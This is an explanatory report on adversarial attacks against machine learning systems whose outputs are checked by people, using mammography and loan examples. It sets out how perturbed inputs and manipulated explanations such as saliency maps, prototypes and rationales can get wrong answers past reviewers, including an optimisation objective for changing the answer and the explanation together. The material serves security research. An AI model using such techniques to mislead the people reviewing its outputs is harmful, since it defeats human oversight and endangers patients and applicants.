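# Attacks on machine learning systems whose outputs and explanations are checked by a person

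## What is a human-in-the-loop system, and what counts as an attack on it?

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person can accept, correct or reject a machine learning model's output before it takes effect. A radiologist who reads a scan alongside a model's assessment works in such a system, and so does a loan officer who can overturn a model's credit decision. The person who checks the output is the reviewer, who may be an expert, an employee or an ordinary user.

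Adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, has mostly assumed that a model's answer takes effect without review, so an attacker only has to make the model give a wrong answer. When a person reviews the answer, the attacker also has to get it past someone who can see the input, the answer and often some reason for the answer. This makes some attacks much harder, but it also gives the attacker new things to manipulate, especially the explanation.

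### One mammogram

Breast cancer screening is a well-documented example. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Each woman has four X-rays, which two radiologists read independently. If either finds something suspicious, the two discuss the case with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for further tests.

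In 260,739 of these examinations, at least one of the two radiologists used software that sorts the images. It tags an examination "normal" when the model rates it highly unsuspicious. When the model rates an examination highly suspicious, the software shows nothing at first. The radiologist reads the images unaided, and an alert appears, with the suspect region marked, only if she finds them unsuspicious. She then has to accept or reject the alert. The alert is the model's answer, and the marked region is its explanation.

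The radiologists overruled the software in both directions. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. They also sent 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged normal to a consensus discussion, and 20 of those women had cancer. The median reading took 16 seconds for an examination tagged normal, 30 for an untagged one and 99 for one with an alert. Plainly healthy images are quicker to read anyway, so we can't tell from these times how much the tag itself shortened the reading.

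Nobody had tampered with these images. Suppose instead that an attacker wants a woman to be sent home even though her mammogram shows a visible tumour. A model labels the mammogram "normal" or "suspicious" and gives an explanation, and one radiologist then decides.

### The standard adversarial example

The usual tool for this is the adversarial example. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define it as an input that someone has modified so that a deployed model misclassifies it or misbehaves. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, spell out the two conditions that most research adds up to:

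1. People do not notice the alteration, so the true class of the input stays the same.
2. The model's predicted class changes.

Researchers call the alteration the perturbation, and they usually keep it small so that people won't notice it. One common measure of its size, the L2 distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's pixel values. An attack has to keep that distance under some limit.

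Only the first condition of this definition involves human judgement: a person who looks at the mammogram must see nothing odd about it. Under this definition, nobody has to see the mammogram together with the word "normal".

The notation of Vadillo and colleagues makes the trouble visible. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, h(x) for the answer a person would give, and y for the truth. The attacker starts from an image on which all three agree and perturbs it until

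f(x) ≠ h(x) = y.

The model is now wrong while the person is still right. If the model's answer takes effect directly, the attack has worked. If the radiologist sees the answer first, she will disagree with it, because the tumour is plainly visible to her. An attack that meets the textbook definition therefore also produces the mismatch a reviewer is there to catch. She may still miss it, since radiologists miss tumours too, and h(x) = y assumes a competent reader and a readable case.

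Studies of medical attacks tend to test only the first condition. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) ranked its attacks by automatic measures of image resemblance, and recommended human-in-the-loop deployment because no defence it tested fully restored the model's accuracy. *When Background Matters* (2026), on models that write text about medical images, had three certified medical interns rate how well each altered image preserved the original. The interns also rated how misleading the resulting text was, but they could compare it with the text for the unaltered image, which a reviewer in a clinic would not have.

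*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* trained image generators to insert cancerous-looking regions into negative mammograms and remove them from positive ones. Five breast imaging radiologists then tried to pick out the manipulated images, but they did not have to make a diagnosis or check a model's answer. Images like these are also hard to fit to the definition. If the tumour has been removed from the picture, a careful radiologist may well see healthy tissue, so h(x) changes along with f(x) while the woman's actual condition is still what the biopsy found.

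### What the reviewer sees besides the answer

In this report, an explanation is whatever the system shows as the reason for its answer. Vadillo and colleagues describe several kinds, which differ in what a radiologist would see.

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, typically as a heat map laid over the image. Some methods compute it from gradients, which measure how much the answer would change if a given pixel changed. Others mask one region at a time and record how the answer changes. Mammography software can show a simpler display, such as the outlined lesion with a suspicion score in *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging.

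A prototype explanation shows representative examples of the class the system has chosen, so the radiologist can judge whether the new image looks like them. Some networks also reach their answer by comparing the image with prototypes.

A rule gives the reason as an if-then statement, which suits data with features people understand, such as age or income. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different answer. For example, the bank would have granted this loan if the applicant had earned more.

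Language models add another kind of explanation, the written rationale, which argues for the answer in prose. It is the easiest kind to read and perhaps the hardest to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the reasoning an AI agent writes out may not reflect what drove its actions.

All of these are computed outputs, like the answer, and an attacker can target them too. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem for image analysts. People generally can't detect adversarial images by eye, so they rely on explanation maps to expose them, but attackers can distort the maps as well. A 2023 survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, treats such attacks as a research area of their own.

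### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim that a system is "vulnerable" or "robust" has no definite meaning.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the goals of disrupting a service and extracting private information from integrity violations, in which the attacker makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker. An attack that causes the woman with the tumour to be sent home, or a healthy woman to be recalled, is an integrity violation.

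The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model's architecture and training data, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the predictions. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. White-box assumptions are very strong, and researchers make them mainly to test a system against the worst case. The NIST taxonomy's white-box category includes adaptive attacks, whose stated assumptions include what the attacker knows about the defences. If human review counts as a defence, the same standard should apply to it, and a worst-case attacker would know what the radiologist sees, how long she has and which cases reach her.

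The most important distinction for the rest of this subject is what the attacker can change. An attacker who controls the input alters the mammogram before the model processes it, but does not change the model. An attacker who controls the model can do things that no single altered image can. For example, Vadillo and colleagues cite work in which further training left a model's accuracy intact but stopped its saliency maps from marking the relevant regions, so every later reviewer would get a good answer with a useless map. An attacker who controls only the explanation text changes neither the image nor the model, but chooses the words that present a wrong answer to the radiologist.

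The NIST taxonomy lists six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model may have, including control of the training data, the model's parameters and the inputs to the deployed model. It does not list control of the explanation, which there is little reason to include unless someone reads the explanation before acting.

### Approving and monitoring

Mitchell and colleagues use "human oversight" broadly to mean the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. The term covers two different jobs. In the first, a person must approve each decision before the system can act on it. In the second, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Mitchell and colleagues trace the first job to debates over autonomous weapons, where someone must authorise a consequential action, and the second to aviation, where someone must prevent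 unintended harm.

When the person does nothing, a decision that needs approval is held up, but one that is only monitored goes ahead. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of an altered traffic sign, which causes a disaster only if the driver of the autonomous car fails to take control in time. A monitor is in the loop, as the term is used here, only while she can still stop the action. An approver who presses the button without looking offers no more protection than an absent monitor. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the EU AI Act therefore requires that overseers be able to interpret outputs, override them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself.

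The term "human-in-the-loop" covers several different arrangements in screening programmes. In the German study, radiologists read every examination, whatever its tag. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, one radiologist read the examinations that the software scored from 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists never saw the software's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software served as an independent third reader, and a high enough score sent the case to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had passed it. An attack that produced a falsely low score in ScreenTrustCAD would remove the third opinion without affecting the radiologists' own readings. In MASAI, it could also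 mean that only one radiologist read the examination instead of two.

There are still good reasons to reduce review. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the MASAI arrangement cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent while the programme found 29 percent more cancers.

### From a fooled model to a wrong decision

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, a paper on human factors in adversarial analysis, hold that an attack succeeds only if the wrong prediction becomes the final decision. It can get there by two routes: the case never reaches a reviewer, or it reaches one who accepts the answer. In probabilities:

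**End-to-end success = P(model fooled) × [P(not reviewed, given fooled) + P(reviewed, given fooled) × P(reviewer accepts, given fooled and reviewed)]**

Some invented round numbers show how the parts combine. An attacker alters 1,000 mammograms that contain tumours, and the model calls 800 of them normal. The clinic passes half of those 800 to a radiologist and acts on the other half directly, which gives 400 wrong decisions at once. Of the 400 the radiologist sees, she accepts the wrong answer in 100. That makes 500 wrong decisions:

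0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.5

A conventional evaluation would report a success rate of 80 percent for this attack, but its end-to-end rate is 50 percent. If the clinic trains its radiologist to accept half as many of the wrong answers she reads, the end-to-end rate falls to 45 percent. If the clinic instead has her read every case, without the training, the rate falls to 20 percent. Training helps less in this example because most of the successful attacks are on cases she does not read.

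The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects the model's wrong answer makes the right decision. This holds when the only choices are "normal" and "suspicious", but can fail when there are many possible diagnoses. The formula also counts tumours the radiologist would have missed on the unaltered image, so an attack's contribution is the increase over that baseline miss rate. If an attacker only writes the explanation for a mistake the model made on its own, the first term becomes the probability that the model is wrong. The formula does not cover attacks that persuade a reviewer to reject a correct answer, which need to be counted separately.

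The formula uses the chance that a case goes unread given that the model was fooled, which can differ from the chance for ordinary cases. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 56.7 percent of examinations that the software tagged normal. With ordinary images, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the group without AI support. But an attacker who wants a tumour missed is trying to get the "normal" tag, and under that arrangement no radiologist reads an image that gets it. The chance of no review given a fooled model is therefore 1, not 0.567, and the end-to-end rate equals the rate at which the attacker fools the model.

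## Which attacks still work when a person sees the answer and the explanation?

Vadillo and colleagues sort attacks by what a reviewer would find wrong with the result. They posted their framework as a preprint in 2021, revised it in 2023 and published a journal version, *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning*, in 2025. The labels A.1 to A.3 and S1 to S8 come from the preprint. They ask what a competent person would conclude from the same input, then compare that with the model's answer and then with its explanation. An attack works if the reviewer finds nothing to object to, or if she objects but can't change the outcome.

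### Four cases of agreement

The first comparison is between the model's answer f(x), the person's answer h(x) and the true class y. Nobody knows y at the time of the decision. In breast screening it may come only from a later biopsy. For a mammogram that contains a tumour, the four possible cases look like this:

| Case | Relation | Model's answer | Radiologist's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
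| 1 | f(x) = h(x) = y | suspicious | suspicious |
| 2 | f(x) ≠ h(x) = y | normal | suspicious |
| 3 | h(x) ≠ f(x) = y | suspicious | normal |
| 4 | f(x) ≠ y and h(x) ≠ y | normal | normal |

When there are more than two possible answers, case 4 has two versions. If the model and the radiologist make the same mistake, she accepts the model's answer. If they make different mistakes, she rejects the model's answer for a bad reason and still gets the diagnosis wrong.

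An ordinary adversarial example starts in case 1 and ends in case 2, where the radiologist can see the error. A better-hidden perturbation leaves the tumour easier for her to see.

Such an attack therefore does harm only where the disagreement has no effect. There may be no time to act on it, as in a self-driving car, or too many cases for anyone to read, as when a platform filters posts automatically. The reviewer may also lack the authority to overrule the model. Vadillo and colleagues cite credit risk and predictions of criminal reoffending as areas where a model's decision can override an expert's judgement. A loan officer who can see that an applicant is sound, but has to follow the score, can't protect against an altered application.

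### Agreeing with an expert's mistake

The argument so far assumes that the person is right. Vadillo and colleagues accept that people rarely misjudge simple things like everyday objects, but expect mistakes in hard tasks such as medical diagnosis and in ambiguous ones such as judging the sentiment of a text. Those mistakes allow a different attack, which they name human error confirmation. It starts in case 3, where the expert is wrong and the model is right, and forces the model to give the expert's wrong answer:

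f(x) = h(x) ≠ y.

The software in the German screening study shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious, so it can catch a tumour she has mistaken for normal tissue. An attacker can stop the alert by lowering the model's score on that mammogram, without having to persuade her of anything. Nothing then prompts her to look again.

An experiment in which nobody attacked the model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), a response to published comments on their melanoma study, tabulates the decisions of 109 physicians who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The physicians diagnosed each lesion without help and again, at least two weeks later, with a model's diagnosis and explanation. When the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, the physician corrected the diagnosis in 199 of 359 cases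 (55 percent). When the model was also wrong, the physician did so in only 19 of 150 cases (13 percent).

If an attacker could make the model wrong on cases it would otherwise get right, and physicians behaved as they did here, the attack would stop them from correcting about 42 of every 100 initial mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because the lesions the model got wrong without an attack may have been harder, and physicians would then have corrected fewer of them whatever the model answered.

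Physicians in other fields also tend to stick with a mistake that a model has confirmed. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis after the model agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of the study's errors.

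Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a model's estimate in view. Among people whose first estimate was wrong, the model's estimate carried a weight of 0.60 in the final answer when it was close to the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was further away. People were also more confident when the model's estimate was close (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). The weights are probably less exact than they look, because it is hard to tell statistically which of two nearly equal numbers a person followed.

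An attacker who wants to use human error confirmation will find it hard to know in advance what the expert will get wrong. The attacker could guess that she is more likely to miss tumours in dense breast tissue, which X-rays show poorly, or could alter every mammogram and accept that she will often see the tumour and overrule the model (case 2). Altering every mammogram would leave the clinic with a series of strange errors to investigate. The attack also needs an expert who forms her own view. If the model's answer is on the screen from the start, she may have no earlier mistake for it to confirm, and the attacker has to rely on her following the model.

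### Adding the explanation

An explanation gives the reviewer something else to check, but it also lets an attacker offer her a reason to believe a wrong answer.

Vadillo and colleagues write A_f(x) for the explanation that comes with the model's answer and A_h(x) for the reasons a person would give. A_f(x) ≈ A_h(x) means that the two agree. The sign ~ means that an explanation fits a particular class, so A_f(x) ~ y means that the explanation gives good reasons for the true class. To limit the number of combinations, they assume here that the person is right for the right reasons. The attacker starts with an input on which the answer and the explanation are both correct, and perturbs it to change either or both.

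In case A.1 the answer stays right and the explanation goes wrong:

f(x) = y, A_f(x) ≠ A_h(x).

Changing only the explanation can do damage, although the textbook definition doesn't count it as an attack because the predicted class stays the same. For example, a model might correctly rate a mammogram as suspicious while the outline on the screen surrounds healthy tissue. A radiologist who checks only the outlined area finds nothing there and may dismiss a correct alert.

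Case A.1.1 is a subtler version, in which the explanation fits the true class but leaves out what matters most for this input. For example, a bank might rightly refuse a loan because the applicant has too much debt, but the explanation cites only a short credit history. A short history is a good reason to refuse a loan, so the loan officer has no cause to object. The applicant waits two years, applies again with the same debts and is refused again. Both decisions were correct, so an end-to-end attack success rate, which counts wrong final decisions, would not count the attack.

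Vadillo and colleagues also count explanations that distort the model's reputation among these attacks. An attacker could make a sound model look discriminatory by having the explanation attribute a refusal to race or religion, or make a biased model look fair by having it give respectable reasons. The company that runs the model has the clearest motive to do the latter, and it would want to deceive an auditor or a regulator.

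In case A.2 the answer and the explanation are both wrong, and what matters to the reviewer is whether they fit each other. If they do, the result is case A.2.1:

f(x) ≠ y, A_f(x) ≠ A_h(x), A_f(x) ~ f(x).

An explanation-conformant attack changes the answer and makes the explanation fit the new one. For example, a model labels a healthy woman's mammogram "suspicious" and outlines a patch of dense tissue that could pass for a mass. Or a loan model approves someone who will default and gives a steady income as the reason. Vadillo and colleagues see this as the most direct extension of the adversarial example to explained models, because a coherent reason can make a person more confident in the wrong answer.

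The reverse attack, where the attacker wants a tumour missed, seems harder. An outline can show where something is, but "normal" means nothing is there, and it isn't obvious what a heat map should highlight to support that. If the map highlights healthy tissue, the radiologist can still look at the rest of the breast, where she'll find the tumour.

In case A.2.2, a total mismatch, the explanation fits neither the model's answer nor the truth. This requires at least three classes, so it can't happen when the only answers are "normal" and "suspicious". For example, a model that names the type of finding might label a tumour "cyst" and justify that answer with example images of calcium deposits. Vadillo and colleagues think this is the hardest case to hide from a reviewer, who can notice that the examples don't match the answer without knowing what the image shows.

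An attacker who only tries to change the answer can't control which of these results occurs. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify signals such as heart traces and found that ordinary attacks tend to disrupt the explanation and spread the highlighting widely over the signal. A clinician used to seeing one short stretch highlighted might well notice.

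Case A.3 is the remaining possibility. The answer is wrong, but the explanation is the one a person would give for the right answer:

f(x) ≠ y, A_f(x) ≈ A_h(x), A_f(x) ~ y.

An attacker who changes the model's answer but keeps an explanation that fits the original class risks an obvious contradiction. If the answer is "normal" and the heat map highlights the tumour, the map draws the radiologist's attention to what the attacker wanted her to miss. Vadillo and colleagues point out that the attacker can avoid the contradiction by finding an explanation that fits both classes, so that it also agrees with the model's answer (A_f(x) ~ f(x)). If the choice is between "cancer" and "harmless cyst", for example, a map that highlights the lump is compatible with either answer, and the radiologist would have looked there too. Wang and colleagues showed that the basic attack is technically possible for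 time series. They forced an answer of their choice while the highlighting still gave a plausible reason for the original class.

### How the form of the explanation matters

The cyst example works because a saliency map shows where the model found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence. The radiologist supplies the interpretation, and she may supply one that fits the model's answer. Maps that highlight several regions, or the whole image evenly, are even vaguer, and Vadillo and colleagues list them among the ambiguous explanations an attacker could aim for when any wrong answer will do. A clinic could reasonably treat such a map as no explanation.

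Prototypes give a person more to check. If the answer is "cyst" and the screen shows typical cysts, the radiologist can check whether this lump has the same smooth edge. An attack will convince her only if the closest prototypes share visible features with the image and the most distant ones don't. Attackers can do this more easily when the prototypes show parts or general concepts, because a fragment can resemble many things. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds Look like Cars*, manipulated networks that base their predictions on prototypes. They warn that visual confirmation bias gives people a false sense of security when the prototypes seem to resemble the image.

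Rules and counterfactuals are easy to read, but the reviewer can't check them just by looking at the input. A rule can cite neutral factors while the model depends on others. In Vadillo and colleagues' reoffending example, a model gives someone a bad assessment for unethical reasons, but the stated rule looks fair. A manipulated counterfactual can recommend changes that wouldn't help. A loan officer with access to the model can test such a recommendation by entering a higher income and seeing whether the answer changes, but an applicant can test it only by earning more and applying again.

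### Eight kinds of deployment

Vadillo and colleagues argue that an attack is realistic only in relation to a particular reader with a particular purpose, and they describe eight situations:

| Scenario | Examples | Attacks they consider applicable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1: nobody can correct the output in time | Self-driving cars, mass content filtering | Anything that changes the answer |
| S2: a developer is debugging or validating the model | Any task | A.1.1, A.2, A.2.1, A.3 |
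| S3: the model's decision outranks the expert's | Reoffending risk, credit risk | Same as S2 |
| S4: the user has no expertise | Banking or malware detection with undisclosed criteria | Any |
| S5: the user has medium expertise | Complex diagnosis, economic forecasts | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3 |
| S6: the user has high expertise | Ambiguous inputs, such as texts or photographs of several objects | A.1.1, A.3, through ambiguity |
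| S7: the user is expert in some respects only | Classification in levels, such as reptile and then species | Answer and explanation must fit what the user knows |
| S8: the explanation matters more than the answer | Predictive maintenance, diagnosis, loans | A.1, A.2.1 |

A single loan decision can fall under several of these scenarios. The applicant doesn't know the bank's criteria (S4) and needs the reason for a refusal more than the refusal itself (S8). The loan officer knows something about credit (S5) but may have to follow the score anyway (S3). The bank's data scientists are in S2 when they investigate complaints about the model. An explanation that would fool the applicant might not fool the data scientists for long, so a claim that an attack "works on explainable credit models" needs to specify who reads the explanation.

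S2 is easy to overlook because the developer isn't approving individual decisions. But people who build self-driving cars use explanations to find out why a model failed, even if no driver ever sees one. If an attacker can make a failure look reasonable to them, they may leave the fault in a product where nobody can correct it in time.

### Why only ambiguity is left against an expert

The rows on expertise (S4 to S7) are based on what the reviewer can compare the output with. An applicant who doesn't know how banks assess credit has no answer or reasons of her own for the system to contradict, so every attack in the list is available to an attacker.

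Someone with medium expertise can't settle the case alone but recognises the relevant features. Vadillo and colleagues use the example of a person who can't diagnose skin cancer but knows that dark spots matter. A heat map that highlights clear skin would look wrong to that person, while one that highlights a dark spot would be convincing whichever diagnosis came with it. To fool this person, the explanation has to be consistent with the visible features, with the answer, or with both. Similarly, a person with partial expertise, who can tell a reptile from a mammal but not one lizard from another, will notice when the model confuses a reptile with a mammal but not when it confuses two species of lizard.

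An expert has her own answer and her own reasons for it. If she can see a tumour, a well-chosen explanation for "normal" won't persude her that it isn't there. This rules out the explanation-conformant attack of case A.2.1, which is promising against everyone else. The only attacks that still work use inputs whose evidence supports more than one answer. For instance, a photograph may show two objects, and the model names and highlights the less prominent one. A sentence may allow two readings. A mammogram may show a lump that looks partly like a cyst and partly like a cancer, so that a good radiologist could defend either diagnosis and only a biopsy could determine which is right.

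The attacker has to find images that are already ambiguous, because a perturbation that people can't notice leaves h(x) unchanged and so can't make an obvious tumour ambiguous. The attacker then has to push the model towards the wrong one of two defensible answers. Radiologists already disagree about such images and models already get some of them wrong, so some of the errors attributed to an attack would have happened without it. The photograph with two objects is also a weak example, because an expert who accepts the name of an object that is in the picture has hardly been deceived.

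Vadillo and colleagues conclude that only ambiguity can mislead a highly expert user, because such a user will by definition realise that an answer or explanation is wrong. This doesn't account for human error confirmation, which they introduce earlier and which concerns an expert who has made a mistake. The two are consistent if the conclusion applies only to cases the expert has judged correctly. When she has judged a case wrongly, the attacker doesn't need ambiguity, because a clearly stated wrong answer that matches hers is enough. Vadillo and colleagues also include A.1.1 in the expert row, which needs a similar qualification. The model's answer is right in that case, so an expert who accepts it is misled about the reasons but not the diagnosis.

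### Testing the framework

The framework is conceptual, and Vadillo, Santana and Lozano report no trials with reviewers. Their released code produces adversarial examples for a chest X-ray classifier and for everyday photographs. It can show that a computer can generate such inputs, but not that a radiologist would accept them. The entries in their table of scenarios are therefore best read as predictions. An attack they list for medium expertise may fail on every loan officer, and one they exclude for experts may sometimes succeed.

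The assumption most likely to fail is that the reviewer's judgement is fixed before she sees the model's answer. In the framework h(x) depends only on the input. In practice she decides after seeing the answer and the explanation, so the quantity that matters is closer to

h(x | f(x), A_f(x)),

the answer she gives to x once she has seen the other two. The two can differ: in the data of Wies and colleagues, physicians who had been right at first switched to the model's wrong answer in 64 of 146 cases, and in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study on chest X-rays, false alarms on eight cases rose from 51.4 to as much as 86.0 percent when the model wrongly rated them abnormal. If that carries over to attacks, an ordinary adversarial example doesn't always stop at case 2. Sometimes the reviewer changes her mind and it ends in case 4, without any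 manipulation of the explanation. These were errors on difficult images, though, and a radiologist is presumably less willing to give up a tumour that she can plainly see.

Half the scenarios depend on expertise, which Vadillo and colleagues admit is difficult to measure. Wies and colleagues note that a clinician's relative performance is hard to judge in a clinic, though it may be related to experience or to the number of lesions seen each week. Their figures also don't show that expertise protects people as the framework would lead us to expect. The 15 best performers gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one in 12 of 26 cases, and the 20 worst performers did so in 6 of 24. The numbers are small, and some of the best group's first answers may have been lucky guesses they weren't very sure of. But a hospital can't assume from these figures that its best diagnosticians are safe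 from a misleading model.

It may be more useful to think of expertise as depending on both the reader and the case. The same radiologist is an expert on a large, bright tumour but closer to a medium-expertise user on a faint one in dense tissue. An attacker who can choose the case can therefore pick one on which the reviewer is less expert, even if every reviewer in the hospital is excellent.

The framework also covers only attackers who perturb an input that the model would otherwise have handled correctly. An attacker who controls the model can produce many of the same combinations of answer and explanation with other methods, such as the hidden triggers that Baniecki and Biecek planted in prototype networks. If an attacker only writes the explanation for a mistake the model made by itself, the reviewer sees what she would see in case A.2.1, but no defence that looks for altered images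 will detect the attack.

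## How hard is it to change the answer and its explanation together?

An attacker who controls only the input must produce both a wrong answer and a suitable explanation with a single perturbation. The difficulty depends heavily on the kind of explanation. Researchers have done this with little difficulty when the explanation is a heat map. Fooling an automated check that compares the answer with a set of learned concepts took a perturbation 12 to 17 times as large as an ordinary attack's, and people could see it.

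### The attacker's problem

Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, t for the answer the attacker wants and m for the explanation the attacker wants. In slightly simplified notation, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, set the problem up like this:

minimise L_answer(f(x′), t) + λ · L_explanation(A_f(x′), m)

subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ ε.

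The first term is small when the model gives the answer t. The second, weighted by λ, is small when the explanation resembles m. The perturbation can be no larger than ε. In the earlier example of the healthy woman's mammogram, t is "suspicious" and m highlights a patch of dense tissue.

Several attacks from the previous section are special cases of this problem. Setting λ to zero gives an ordinary adversarial example. If t is the answer the model already gave, only the explanation changes. If m is the map for the unaltered image, the explanation stays the same while the answer changes. The attack is explanation-conformant when m fits t.

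The attacker needs an input that meets three requirements: it gets the answer t, its explanation is close to m, and it is within ε of the original. Adding a requirement can only remove candidates. It may remove almost none of them or all of them, depending on how strongly the requirements conflict.

*Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language Explanations*, by Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro, gives a rough idea of the difficulty. The target model names the activity in a photograph and writes a sentence to justify its answer. One attack, which recolours parts of the photograph and needs only the model's output, changed the named activity about 80 percent of the time. When the written reason also had to stay close to the original, success fell to 64.6 percent. A second attack, which used photo filters, met both requirements 63.1 percent of the time, and 47.6 percent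 when the search also tried to keep the picture similar to the original. The search method changed too, so the extra requirement may not account for the whole drop.

### Changing the explanation alone

Researchers first showed that they could change an explanation without changing the answer. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) did this with saliency maps for 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. In one example the model still labelled a picture "trailer truck", but the map now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

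They also counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Even random noise that changed no pixel by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 left an average overlap of less than 30 percent. A reader would see less change in the maps than this figure suggests, because random noise left their overall shape largely intact. The deliberate attacks moved the map's centre of mass, which a person would be much more likely to notice.

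Explanations by example were also fragile. For each of 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, Ghorbani and colleagues found the training images that most influenced the model's answer. After a small perturbation to the picture, only two of the original top five training images remained on average.

They explain why this works using the simplest saliency map, the gradient of the model's score. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero, so the map can't change. A deep network is far from linear, and an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each add up. In tests on 1,000 small images, the direction that changed the map fastest was often roughly perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer fastest. An attacker can therefore change one without changing the other very much.

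Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that the attacker can choose what the new explanation map looks like. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like the map for a cat, and another so that its map spelled out a sentence saying the map had been manipulated. They tried six explanation methods on 100 images each. The classification never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

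The geometry is easiest to see on a hiking map. Every point on a contour line has the same height, and the steepest way uphill is at right angles to the line. Where the line bends sharply, a few steps along it leave you at the same height but swing the uphill direction round. In the network, height corresponds to the score for the predicted class, and the uphill direction is the gradient, which is also the saliency map. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for two nearby inputs p and q with the same score,

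‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ κ · d(p, q),

where h is the normalised gradient map, κ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood and d is the distance between the inputs measured along the surface of constant score. Common image networks are built from flat pieces that meet at kinks, and at a kink the curvature has no limit. Dombrowski and colleagues rounded off the kinks in a copy of the network and used the copy to compute the maps. This recovered the original explanations, and the smoothed maps were harder to attack directly, though not immune. The proof covers only gradient maps, but smoothing also helped with the other methods they tried.

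### Changing both

Zhang and colleagues then attacked the answer and the map at the same time. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier and the method that draws the map. They tested two classifiers and four map methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In 96 to 100 percent of cases, the classifiers gave the answer the attacker had picked at random, about as often as under an ordinary attack.

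That rate covers only the answer. Zhang and colleagues assessed the maps separately, measuring how much each overlapped with the map for the unaltered photograph (the shared area divided by the combined area). They considered a map plausible if its overlap was above 0.5. The average overlap was above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for one. We can't tell from an average how many photographs met both conditions, so the joint success rate could be well below 96 percent.

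This main experiment also paired the old explanation with a new answer, which a reviewer might find contradictory. A second experiment is more relevant to explanation-conformant attacks. Its target was a map that highlighted a randomly placed patch, unrelated to the picture's content. The classifier still gave the chosen answer at least 99 percent of the time. For three of the four explanation methods, the resulting map was much closer to the target map (average distances of 0.04 to 0.15) than to the original map (0.42 to 0.50). The attack only partly worked on the plain gradient method, where the average distances were 0.10 to the target and 0.16 to the original. An attacker who can put the highlight anywhere can presumably also put it where it supports the wrong answer.

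The main attack, repeated on a competition-winning classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion, produced an average overlap above 0.62 for every method. This is again a computed overlap, and a dermatologist might judge the maps differently.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to a gap between the classifier and the explanation. Each explanation method captures one aspect of how the network behaves, such as its gradients, the activity in a late layer or the effect of masking part of the image, so an attacker has to manipulate only that aspect to produce a plausible explanation. In support, they found that a perturbation built to produce a plausible map with one method rarely did so with another. Showing the reviewer maps from two methods might therefore expose an attack, although an attacker who knows about both can add a term for each to the optimisation. The survey *Adversarial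 attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* gives an example in which an average over several methods resisted an attack better than the single method it targeted.

Some maps are tied more closely to the answer than others. Integrated gradients divides a change in the model's score among the pixels, in shares that add up to the whole change. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that if the original image is the starting point, the absolute values of the shares must add up to at least the change in score. An attacker therefore can't change the answer without changing some of the attribution. But the result doesn't restrict where the attribution changes, and the attacker can spread the change over the roughly 50,000 pixels in a photograph of the size they used.

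### A check that is harder to pass

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, replaced the map with concepts that a computer can compare directly with the answer. One of their test sets was CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. They defined one concept for each of the 45 pairs of classes, as whatever those two classes share and the others lack. They then added an output layer to a trained classifier and taught it to detect all 45 concepts.

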